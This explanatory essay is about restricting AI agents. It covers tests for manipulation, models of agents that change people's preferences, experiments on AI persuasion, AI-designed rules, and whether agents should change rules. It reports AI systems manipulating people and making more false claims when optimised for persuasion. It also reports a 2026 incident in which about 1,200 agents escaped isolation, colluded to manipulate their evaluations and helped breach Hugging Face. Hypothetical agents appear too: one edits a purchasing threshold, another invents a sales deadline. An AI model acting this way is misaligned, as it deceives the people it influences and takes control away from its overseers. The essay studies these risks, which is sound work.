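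An unrestricted agent that optimises perfectly scores at least as well as a restricted one, because it could always copy the restricted agent's behaviour. Real agents optimise imperfectly, so a restricted agent can score higher. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the second step looks attractive but leads to a very bad outcome. An agent that looked all the way to the end would also earn 91.

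The cost in value relative to the ideal agent can never be negative, because the ideal agent could also limit itself to scheduling. The cost is zero when the forbidden actions would add no value. For example, a clinic would lose nothing by forbidding its agent to persuade or lobby if its patients already understood why follow-ups matter and it already opened on Saturdays.

The capability cost of the restriction is highest when the unrestricted agent would have behaved well anyway. If frightening messages save only 14 appointments, the unrestricted agent chooses to explain instead and delivers 35, which raises the cost from 5 to 15. If redefinition also takes only 9 off the count, perhaps because an auditor checks most of the records, the agent asks for new hours instead. It then delivers 45, the same as the ideal agent, and the cost rises to 25. So as a clinic gets better at measuring what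 it wants, the restriction prevents less harm and its capability cost rises.

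## Legitimate persuasion

Honest explanation accounted for 15 of the 25 points that separated the clinic's restricted agent from the ideal one. To recover those 15 points, the designers have to allow legitimate persuasion while still ruling out manipulation. Legitimate persuasion here means changing someone's mind by means they could inspect and would accept, such as true and relevant reasons. Writers on manipulation disagree about how to recognise it.

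### Three tests for manipulation

One common test counts influence as manipulative when it is intentional and covert. Carroll and colleagues (2023) treat these as two of four dimensions of manipulation, alongside incentives and harm. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) discuss a definition of intent that doesn't require an AI to have a mind like ours. Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. A clinic agent that puts "Oncology" in the sender line has this intent if it picks the word because it predicts higher attendance, but not if it is just following a template.

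Intent is harder to establish when training has taught an agent a tactic that nobody planned. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at the aims of the designers or the user, the purpose of the product, or the effects someone could have foreseen, as negligence law does. The clinic could reasonably be expected to foresee that an agent rewarded for attendance might start frightening people.

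Covertness is an imperfect sign of manipulation. Franklin and colleagues accept that more hidden influence is usually more manipulative, but they point to guilt trips as an exception. A patient who reads "the doctor stayed late for you and you didn't come" can see that the message is meant to make her feel guilty, and it may still work.

A different test is whether the influence bypasses the person's reason. This rules out the guilt trip, since the doctor's late evening has no bearing on whether the patient needs an appointment. But it allows a message that gives her only the most alarming true statistics, because she is still reasoning well, though from a bad selection of facts. A third test is whether she would reject the influence on reflection if she understood how it worked.

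| Message to a patient | Hidden? | Bypasses reason? | Rejected on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reasons why the follow-up matters | No | No | No |
| Hint of cancer when cancer is unlikely | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| "The doctor stayed late for you" | No | Yes | Probably |
| Only the most alarming true statistics | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plain reminder, timed for when she reads her messages | Yes | Yes | No |

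Only the last column, reflection, matches what most people would probably say about all five messages. The timed reminder fails both of the other tests, although hardly anyone would mind it. But reflection is the hardest test to apply, because an agent has to predict what a person would think after an exercise she will probably never do. Designers will mostly have to rely on hiddenness and bypassed reason as evidence, and use reflection to settle the cases where those two mislead.

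### Training against "covert"

A sceptic can object that "covert" is too vague to train against. Training needs a score for each message, but any message can play on some reader's fears. Most patients find "Your results are ready" routine, but it terrifies someone whose mother heard the same words before a diagnosis. If covertness depends on the reader and on local custom, the agent has no stable standard to learn from.

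One attempt to define manipulation precisely draws a boundary around a person and counts only influence that crosses it without her letting it in. This doesn't help much, because every message, honest or not, reaches her through her eyes or ears, and someone still has to determine which messages bypass her judgement.

The objection is right that no list of forbidden words is enough, but a property that varies between readers can still be measured. Designers could tell some readers what the agent is trying to do and how, tell others nothing, and compare the agent's effect on the two groups. Influence that depends on being hidden should shrink when it is disclosed. The agent would then earn credit only for the effect that remains after disclosure.

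Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Just the Facts*. They had an AI argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory, and warned one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale in the warned group and 10.9 points in the unwarned group, so the effect was about 83% as large with the warning. That percentage is rough, because each comparison in the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more.

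Disclosure would miss some manipulation. A guilt trip still works after the agent discloses its aim, and a reader who knows that aim still doesn't know which of the agent's claims are false. An agent trained against this measure for long enough might also specialise in pressure that works even when disclosed. Designers would need to check separately whether the agent's claims are true and relevant.

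For emotions such as fear, designers can avoid having to define legitimate persuasion. A recommender may use covert methods because nothing in its training discourages them and they are often the easiest route to reward. A path-specific objective removes the reward for frightening messages, whether covert or open. Doing the same for beliefs would also remove the reward for honest explanation.

### When the person doing the reflecting has changed

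The reflection test assumes that the person reflecting has settled values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what happens without that assumption. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and truly content, which would have horrified her earlier self.

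Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step. The ordinary version has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states, which cover anything that affects how a person evaluates the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world:

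$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Their simplest case is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob as he is now rates that at −100. Once converted, he rates each further helping at +100. If the AI shows him the content at all $H$ steps and adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is

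$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Leaving Bob alone scores 0, so converting him scores higher from the third step onwards. The paper also includes a proof of a general version for situations with two cognitive states, where a person who changes cannot change back. If the changed person would give sufficiently higher ratings on average, an agent that plans far enough ahead will change them.

An obvious response is to use somebody else's ratings. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this, each amounting to a different notion of alignment.

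| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | The agent gains by making them easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as they are at the start | It can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the agent | It gives up on helping them improve on that, and some bad influence remains |
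| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the agent leaves their development unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Clickbait still pays, and the agent is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the agent may still push them away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each at least as well off as under inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

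Ordinary chatbot training resembles the final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or an air of authority may already have swayed them. Path-specific objectives fall under natural shifts and have the same weakness that caused the clinic to lose its honest explanations.

Relying on a person's initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent influence either. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him. An assistant that serves his initial preferences motivates him to become one. When Derek finds that he hates the life, the assistant keeps motivating him to write because his initial preferences favored it.

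A shorter planning horizon doesn't always help either. Converting Bob brings rewards only after a delay, so a short-sighted agent would not try it. But the same agent favours clickbait, which gets a click today and loses readers' trust in the site later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

ParetoUD, which the authors propose themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if

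$$\mathbb{E}U_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathbb{E}U_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing and $\mathbb{E}U_\theta$ is the total reward that the person in state $\theta$ would expect. Among the policies that qualify, the agent picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making another worse off. Bob's two versions want opposite things, so the agent does nothing. The authors conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are impractically cautious, and that designers will have to make difficult moral judgements about which influence is acceptable.

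### How far the argument reaches

The eight failures come from toy examples. One example is enough, as Carroll and colleagues say, to show that a notion of alignment can fail, but it doesn't show how often that would happen. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designers know every reward function and how each one changes. Without that assumption, the designers' problem would only be harder.

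The veto in ParetoUD is more questionable. It belongs to every version of the person that some policy could produce, including a Bob who exists only if the AI feeds him conspiracies. People don't usually think that a state someone could reach only through deception should limit what others may do for them now. But designers can't exclude that Bob without deciding which changes are legitimate, and ParetoUD was meant to spare them that decision.

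A gap in the list that matters more for persuasion is that all eight notions specify whose evaluation counts, but none covers how the agent brought the change about. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story about Bob, with the same numbers, can make the influence seem desirable, and conclude that the formal structure alone may not identify the right answer. A likely reason is that the structure leaves out the agent's method. Most people will judge Bob's change of mind differently if it came from sound evidence than if it came from fabrications, even if the ratings before and after are the same in both cases.

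The framework allows for this because designers can assign value to whole histories, including the agent's actions, and so could penalise lying directly. The paper also suggests letting people evaluate the changes in themselves, though its model can't yet express this. Its result therefore counts strongly against trying to avoid manipulation by choosing the right version of the person, but less strongly against a rule about methods. Such a rule is still a moral judgement, but "don't lie to patients" is easier to defend than a ruling on whether Derek should write poetry. The rule wouldn't protect Derek, though, because an assistant could encourage him using only true and relevant reasons and he would still end up a miserable poet.

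### What persuasion is worth when it works

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence for beneficial persuasion by AI. In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

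*Science*, which published the article, has since issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the authors found they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently between the manuscript and the published analysis, and that problems in the public dataset made some reported values hard to reproduce. *Data from*, a correction archive by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, repeats the main claims. The replications therefore deserve more weight than the original.

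*Just the Facts* reports two experiments with 2,193 participants in all. In the one with a control group, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points after the AI argued against it and by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat, such as one about cats and dogs. Most people who began on the "true" side of the scale still leaned that way after hearing the AI's arguments, but 23% ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

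In the other experiment, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time. When they told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points, slightly more than the 10.9 in the standard version. When they told it to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. This smaller drop also suggests that the standard version didn't work merely by making people think about their theory, since this group had to do that too.

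The result with the informing AI is encouraging for the clinic because it suggests that an agent may be able to change minds usefully without being rewarded for changing them. If the clinic rewards its agent for giving patients accurate and relevant information, it could get most of the benefit of explanation while giving the agent less reason to pressure them. The clinic would have to test this, because reminding someone why a follow-up matters is a different task from rebutting a conspiracy theory.

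The effect doesn't seem to depend on people deferring to a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a preregistered experiment with 955 participants in which the effect held even when they thought the AI was human. How far the effect spreads to other beliefs is less certain. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), debunking theories about the killing of Charlie Kirk did not make participants less conspiratorial about a later mass shooting. Their belief in other popular theories fell by 3.3 points, but the drop was barely significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

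Persuasion can also get people to give money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. The 2,888 participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with participants who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected no effect from either conversation.

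The donations did some good, but it is unclear how much of the AI's advantage came from legitimate persuasion. The researchers told the AI to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. But participants also rated it much higher than the canvassers on escalating their commitment, a technique that can work without giving people a reason. The researchers caution that these ratings may reflect only a general sense of having been convinced.

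### More claims and more false claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, shows what can happen when developers optimise for persuasion itself. In the study, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to win them over to a given position. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

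Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence worked better than storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy tested. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.

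Training had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that predicted how far each candidate reply would shift a person's opinion, and had open-weight models send the highest-scoring of at least twelve replies. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points, although nobody had told the models to make false claims. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

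The false claims may be a by-product of this pressure rather than the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points with no significant change in persuasion. If falsehoods add little to persuasion, a rule against them need not make models much less persuasive.

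Four 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, help explain where the AI's persuasive power comes from. In one experiment, the AI competed against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

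When the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages at human writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied.

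The effect on political opinions mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later. An agent that speaks to the same patient every month might not leave the effect that long to fade.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a restriction on how an AI may persuade people in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In one experiment the researchers allowed GPT-4o to lie, and in another they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

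| Instructions to GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May lie | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Truthful arguments only | 818 | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

Nine in ten of the theories were false, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth. When the AI argued against the theories, the truth rule reduced its effect by 1.9 points compared with the same model without the rule, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When it argued for them, the rule removed more than half of the effect. This is consistent with the number of claims being important. An AI can probably replace a false claim with a true one when its case is sound, but it runs short of true claims when its case is bad. The comparison is between separately recruited groups, but it is the closest available to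 a direct measurement of how much persuasive effect an AI loses by using only honest methods.

Part of the protection came from the model not arguing as instructed. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out accurate facts. When it did comply, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. Checking each sentence for truth would not catch this, so designers also need a rule about what the agent leaves out.

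Models also differ in whether they need such an instruction. The researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 tried in 21%, and on average, the people it talked to believed the theories less afterward.

### A tutor

Suppose a school rewards an AI tutor for its pupils' test results. The tutor can raise those results only by changing what pupils believe. If the designers treat beliefs as delicate state and hold them at a baseline, every lesson scores the same as no lesson, and the tutor has no reason to teach. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main value may lie in their influence.

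Separating the tutor's effects on a pupil more finely helps a little. The designers could let the tutor pursue its objective by changing her knowledge of fractions, but exclude whatever it gains through her attachment to it or her fear of disappointing her parents. It would then have no incentive to make her dependent or anxious, though it could still teach badly.

Suppose a pupil thinks that 1/8 is larger than 1/4 because 8 is larger than 4. An AI tutor could show her a pizza cut into four slices and then into eight. Or it could tell her that the fraction with the bigger number at the bottom is always smaller, which is true of 1/8 and 1/4 but not of 3/4 and 2/3. If the test contains only fractions with a 1 on top, she could get full marks after either lesson. Both lessons also work by changing the same variable, her beliefs about fractions. The designers can hold that variable fixed or let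 the tutor influence it, but neither choice allows the pizza lesson while ruling out the false rule. When the tutor's task is to change a belief, the designers have to restrict how it does so.

The school could have an overseer judge each explanation for truth, relevance and whether the pupil can check it herself, much as a MONA overseer approves individual steps. The truth requirement should be somewhat flexible, because teachers tell young children that they can't take 5 from 3, which holds only until the children learn about negative numbers. The reflection test works well here, because hardly anyone disputes that the pupil is a better judge once she knows more mathematics. She would then probably forgive the remark about 5 and 3 but resent the rule about fractions.

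### A refusal of treatment

In a second case, a woman with failing kidneys tells her doctor's AI assistant that she doesn't want dialysis. She may believe that she would have to live in hospital, which is false, and the assistant should correct that mistake. Or she may have watched her brother go through dialysis and decided that she doesn't want that life. That decision is hers, and if she understands the facts, the assistant has nothing to correct.

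An assistant that is rewarded when patients accept treatment will keep urging it in both situations. The hospital could instead reward the assistant when the patient can explain in her own words what dialysis involves, what it would probably do for her, what it would require of her and what happens without it. The designers would treat her final choice as delicate state and exclude it from the score. The assistant then works to change her factual beliefs but gets no reward for her agreeing to dialysis.

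Some of her reasons will mix fact and value. If she says her daughter would have to give up work to look after her, the assistant can explain what help exists and suggest she ask her daughter what she is willing to do, but it shouldn't answer for her daughter.

The rule against selective truth matters most in a conversation like this one. A list of survival figures that omits exhaustion and travel could be accurate and still push her towards a yes. Too many claims can do the same, since a sick person can't weigh 37 of them in one sitting. The hospital could hold the assistant to a doctor's pace. In the experiments on political opinions, limiting the AI to human speed and length reduced its effect by about 4 points. That is only a rough estimate for the hospital, because the participants were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship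 can be unusually effective.

No test of reflection fully settles the case. She may later be glad that she accepted under pressure, as Alice was glad of her fast food, but if she refuses and dies, she can't be asked later. ParetoUD would probably keep the assistant silent, because some version of her would rather not have the conversation. She would then go on believing that dialysis means living in hospital. Rewarding understanding avoids that outcome, but some patients who would have come to welcome the treatment will still refuse it, and their loss is part of the capability cost of the restriction.

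### A sales agent

A sales agent differs from the tutor and the doctor's assistant because its principal and the person it persuades want different things. A mattress shop wants to make a sale, while the shopper wants to buy a mattress only if it's a good one. The shopper knows this, so the agent can recommend the shop's products without deceiving anyone, as long as it doesn't pose as an impartial adviser.

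Suppose an AI agent sells mattresses to 10 of every 100 shoppers with an honest description, and to 16 when it adds the false claim "this price ends tonight." The shop might try to make the agent honest by counting only the mattresses that customers keep for 30 days, since the harm from bad influence can take time to show. If 1 of the 10 buyers who got the honest description returns the mattress, and 3 of the 16 who got the false claim do, the honest description earns 9 counted sales and the false claim earns 13. Lying still scores higher because most buyers never find out that the price stayed the same, and their later regret can discourage only deception that they discover.

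The shop therefore has to check the claim itself, which is easy here because the shop sets the price. Flattery and selective comparisons are harder to check. The agent could truthfully say that a mattress won an award and leave out that it sags within two years. A workable rule would require the agent to volunteer any fact it has good reason to think would change the shopper's decision. Shops don't usually ask that much of human staff, but human staff can't produce a tailored argument in under a second.

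Harm to patients counted against the value the clinic received, but the shop may lose nothing when a customer overpays. If it gives up the false deadline, it loses 4 kept sales per 100 shoppers, and the benefit goes to the shoppers, who are not the agent's principal. Whether a shop would accept that loss while its rivals' agents keep inventing deadlines depends on competition and the law.

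## Changing rules and institutions

Saturday opening accounted for the other 10 of the 25 points between the clinic's restricted agent and the ideal one. The agent can't open the clinic on Saturdays by itself, so it needs the managers to change a rule. It could bring about such a change in several ways, and designers can forbid one without forbidding the rest.

### Four acts

Suppose an agent buys a company's supplies, and company policy requires three quotes for every order above £200. The finance director might ask the agent to design a new purchasing policy. The agent might point out, without being asked, that the three-quote rule costs more than it saves. It might campaign against the rule by writing to every department head, raising the subject again with each order and timing its messages for the budget round. Or it might change the rule directly by editing the threshold in the purchasing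 software.

When an agent designs a rule on request, a person starts the process and a person decides. When the agent points out a problem, it starts the process, but a person still decides. When the agent campaigns for a change, a person still formally decides, but the agent does what it can to determine the outcome. When the agent edits the software, it makes the decision itself.

| Act | Strict restriction | Strict, plus a duty to report | Honest advocacy allowed | No restriction |
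|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design a rule on request | Only rules for others | Only rules for others | Yes | Yes |
| Point out a bad rule | Only if asked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Campaign for a change | No | No | By legitimate persuasion | By any means |
| Change the rule itself | No | No | No | Yes, if it can |

The strict agent may draft the company's travel policy, because the policy is its assigned work and not a way to raise some other score. This doesn't hold for the purchasing policy, because a lax one would make the agent's later orders easier to process. The table also applies only if nobody has given the agent authority to adjust rules within limits.

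An agent with a duty to report bad rules needs a separate reward for reporting them. If its objective excludes everything it could gain from a rule change, it otherwise has no reason to mention a bad rule, just as the clinic's agent had no reason to explain why follow-ups matter.

### What AI has designed on request

Researchers have studied commissioned design far more than the other three acts. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an AI planner to set income tax in a simulated economy whose workers are also AI agents. The workers gather and trade wood and stone and build houses for coins, and some earn more per house than others. Each worker maximises its own utility, which rises with after-tax income and falls with labour. The planner sets a rate for every income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal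 shares.

The planner and the workers both learn by trial and error, which makes training unstable because a new tax changes which work pays, and the workers' response changes which tax is best. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers practise under random taxes before the planner's main training began.

They first checked the method in a simple economy of 100 workers, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the optimal tax. The planner chose almost the same schedule. In the richer economy with four workers, the planner beat the formula by over 8% on a utilitarian measure of welfare and by over 12% on the product of equality and productivity. With ten workers, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. The formula falls short there because it assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. In the simulation, when the richest builder faced a higher rate, it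 bought less wood and stone, so the poorest gatherers earned less too.

Zheng and colleagues describe their results as a first step that is not ready for real policy, and a follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), explicitly declines to endorse its policies for actual policymaking. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that the original planner taxed every income level at more than 50% and lower incomes at up to 80%, which few governments would consider. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's ranking depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the simulation including every way workers can respond.

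In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people vote on a redistribution rule that an AI designed for a game. Four players receive coins each round, one of them often more than the rest, and choose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the rule determines what each player gets back. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained the AI to find the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

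| Rival to the AI's rule | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back their own contribution plus growth | 60.8% |
| Payment by the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule that an AI designed for purely rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees with about an hour's training | 62.4% |

The winning rule also paid players by the fraction they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It was not reliably more popular than plain payment by fraction when players started with the most unequal numbers of coins. Under inequality, the rule designed for rational players paid mostly the three poorer players, the richer one soon stopped contributing, and all four ended up with less. An agent that redesigns a rule based on wrong assumptions about how people will behave can hurt the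 people the rule favours.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) addresses an earlier stage, when a group hasn't yet agreed on what it wants. Its system, the Habermas Machine, starts from members' short written opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes the steps. One language model drafts perhaps 32 candidate group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner. Members then write critiques, and the system revises the statement.

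The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups also ended up less divided. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight, which might be good or bad depending on the statement's purpose. The study is better evidence that AI can help people agree on what a rule should achieve than that it can write the rule, because the AI wrote group statements rather than rules.

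In a more recent study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had an AI divide a common pool that could run out among four players. Players could keep what they received or return some of it to the pool, where it grew by 40%. In the first experiment, 640 people played in groups for up to 40 rounds. When everyone received equal shares, players relied on others to contribute and the pool usually collapsed. When shares followed past contributions, players who gave nothing were permanently excluded, and no group still had all four players at the end. The AI cut players off often but briefly, and it was more generous when the pool was full. Its groups earned about 150% more than groups under the best hand-made rule, with less inequality. The researchers then studied the AI's behaviour and wrote a simpler rule they could explain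 to players. This rule sustained the pool equally well, and players liked it more.

Tacchetti and colleagues still judged in 2025 that the field was largely at the proof-of-concept stage. They warn that participants who know their behaviour will train the system may act strategically to sway the rule. Work in 2026 has moved towards rules for AI agents themselves. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing the results. Törnberg illustrates the approach with MoltJournal, a scientific journal he operates for AI research agents, which must review other submissions as one condition of publishing.

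In the experiments with taxes, votes, statements and pools, people chose the goal. In the simulated economy, that choice affected which tax did better. The Saez tax always beat a simplified US federal tax on utilitarian welfare, but it often lost when Zheng and colleagues scored the taxes by equality multiplied by productivity. The AI designers also had no stake in the outcome, since the planner pays no tax and the redistributor holds no coins. The experiments are good evidence for the value of commissioning AI to design rules, but they did not test an agent that decides for itself that a rule is bad, picks the standard to judge it by and profits from the change. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that their results support "AI government".

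### The case for letting agents change rules

The argument that a restricted agent loses something valuable here starts from a premise that is hard to dispute, which is that bad rules limit the results of some tasks however well the agent performs them. In the common-pool game, only 5% of groups under equal shares still had all four players in the last round, compared with at least a third of groups with the same sort of players under the AI's rule. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives a more serious example. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys considered patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Critics objected that the system could be unfair to older people and neglected medical urgency. A new formula with ten variables won wide praise, but the reform took 20 years.

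The second premise is that an agent may notice a bad rule before anyone else. The purchasing agent handles every order, while the finance director sees quarterly totals. In the simulated economy, high earners discovered that they could cut their tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Zheng and colleagues think such strategies would have been hard to derive from theory. But noticing first helps the principal only if the agent also reports what it notices. These agents found the weakness by exploiting it and had no reason to tell the planner.

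Finally, an agent that takes a bad rule as given will either do worse or work around it. The tax-gaming workers accepted the tax schedule as it was and paid everything they owed, but they still defeated part of the schedule's purpose. Forbidding an agent to change rules doesn't prevent such workarounds, and may encourage them by leaving the agent no other way to improve its score.

If all three premises hold, the restriction has a capability cost. Its size depends on whether people would have spotted the flaw anyway, and how soon. But the premises support only a right to report the flaw. An agent might well recover the clinic's 10 points with a single message to the managers about how many patients had asked for Saturday appointments. The case for letting agents campaign or change the rule themselves requires a further premise, that whoever is responsible for the rule would ignore a good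 report or act on it too late.

The kidney reform seems to support that further premise, since 20 years is a long time for patients to wait. But much of the process was spent asking patients, doctors and others what a fair allocation would be. An agent that rewrote the formula in an afternoon would have skipped those consultations and had to decide by itself what was fair.

### The case for fixed rules

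Rules also set the penalties that deter agents from breaking them, and these penalties work only if the agents cannot rewrite them. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety proposal on this idea. As in Becker's model of crime, the penalty has to outweigh what an agent could gain by breaking a rule, so that no agent has a reason to break one alone, whatever its private goals.

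The rules are set out in a public chart that lists standings, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the observable behaviour that moves an agent from one to another. Software outside the agents' code monitors the agents and applies the sanctions, and the chart stays fixed while they run. This makes the system easier to check. Inspecting every pair of agents for bad interactions takes $N(N-1)/2$ inspections, or 719,400 for 1,200 agents, whereas Pierucci and colleagues' chart needs to be verified only once. If agents could revise the rules, each revision would make that verification out of date. Their guarantee is theoretical, however, and assumes that the monitoring reliably catches violations.

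Agents can also gain by weakening the rules that bind them. Törnberg cites an incident from July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the evaluation worked. This was not institutional reform, but it shows that agents may put great effort into influencing how they are judged, which is a reason to be suspicious when an agent recommends looser rules for itself.

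Even well-meant changes can do more harm than good when many agents make them. Suppose a company has 50 departments, each with its own agent, and each agent can relax one shared control. Relaxing it saves the agent's department £1,000 a year but adds £1,500 to the company's expected annual fraud losses, which are spread evenly across all departments. The agent's department bears only £30 of that, so it gains £970. If all 50 agents do this, the company saves £50,000 a year but expects to lose an extra £75,000 to fraud. Each agent judged its own department's figures correctly, yet the controls no longer serve their purpose.

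Fixed rules can deteriorate too. A sanction that exceeded every possible gain from cheating last year may be too small once agents find a more profitable way to cheat. Törnberg argues that institutions need continual revision because participants adapt to them. For example, agents that must review papers in order to publish may write superficial reviews or trade favourable ones. Pierucci and colleagues also allow for revision, since they treat the search for better charts as a research problem, and the chart has to stay fixed only while the agents are running under it.

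The dispute is mostly about who revises the rules. Törnberg draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who distinguished three kinds of rules. Operational rules govern everyday conduct, collective-choice rules govern how people change the operational rules, and constitutional rules settle who has the authority to make those changes. The £200 threshold is an operational rule. The rule that the finance director sets it is a collective-choice rule, and the board's power to give her that job is constitutional. Törnberg would let people decide the purposes and acceptable risks, and let agents choose how to pursue those purposes. An agent that reports a bad threshold leaves the finance director in charge. If it edits the threshold in the software, it also changes who sets thresholds, even if the new number is better.

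### The three-quote rule

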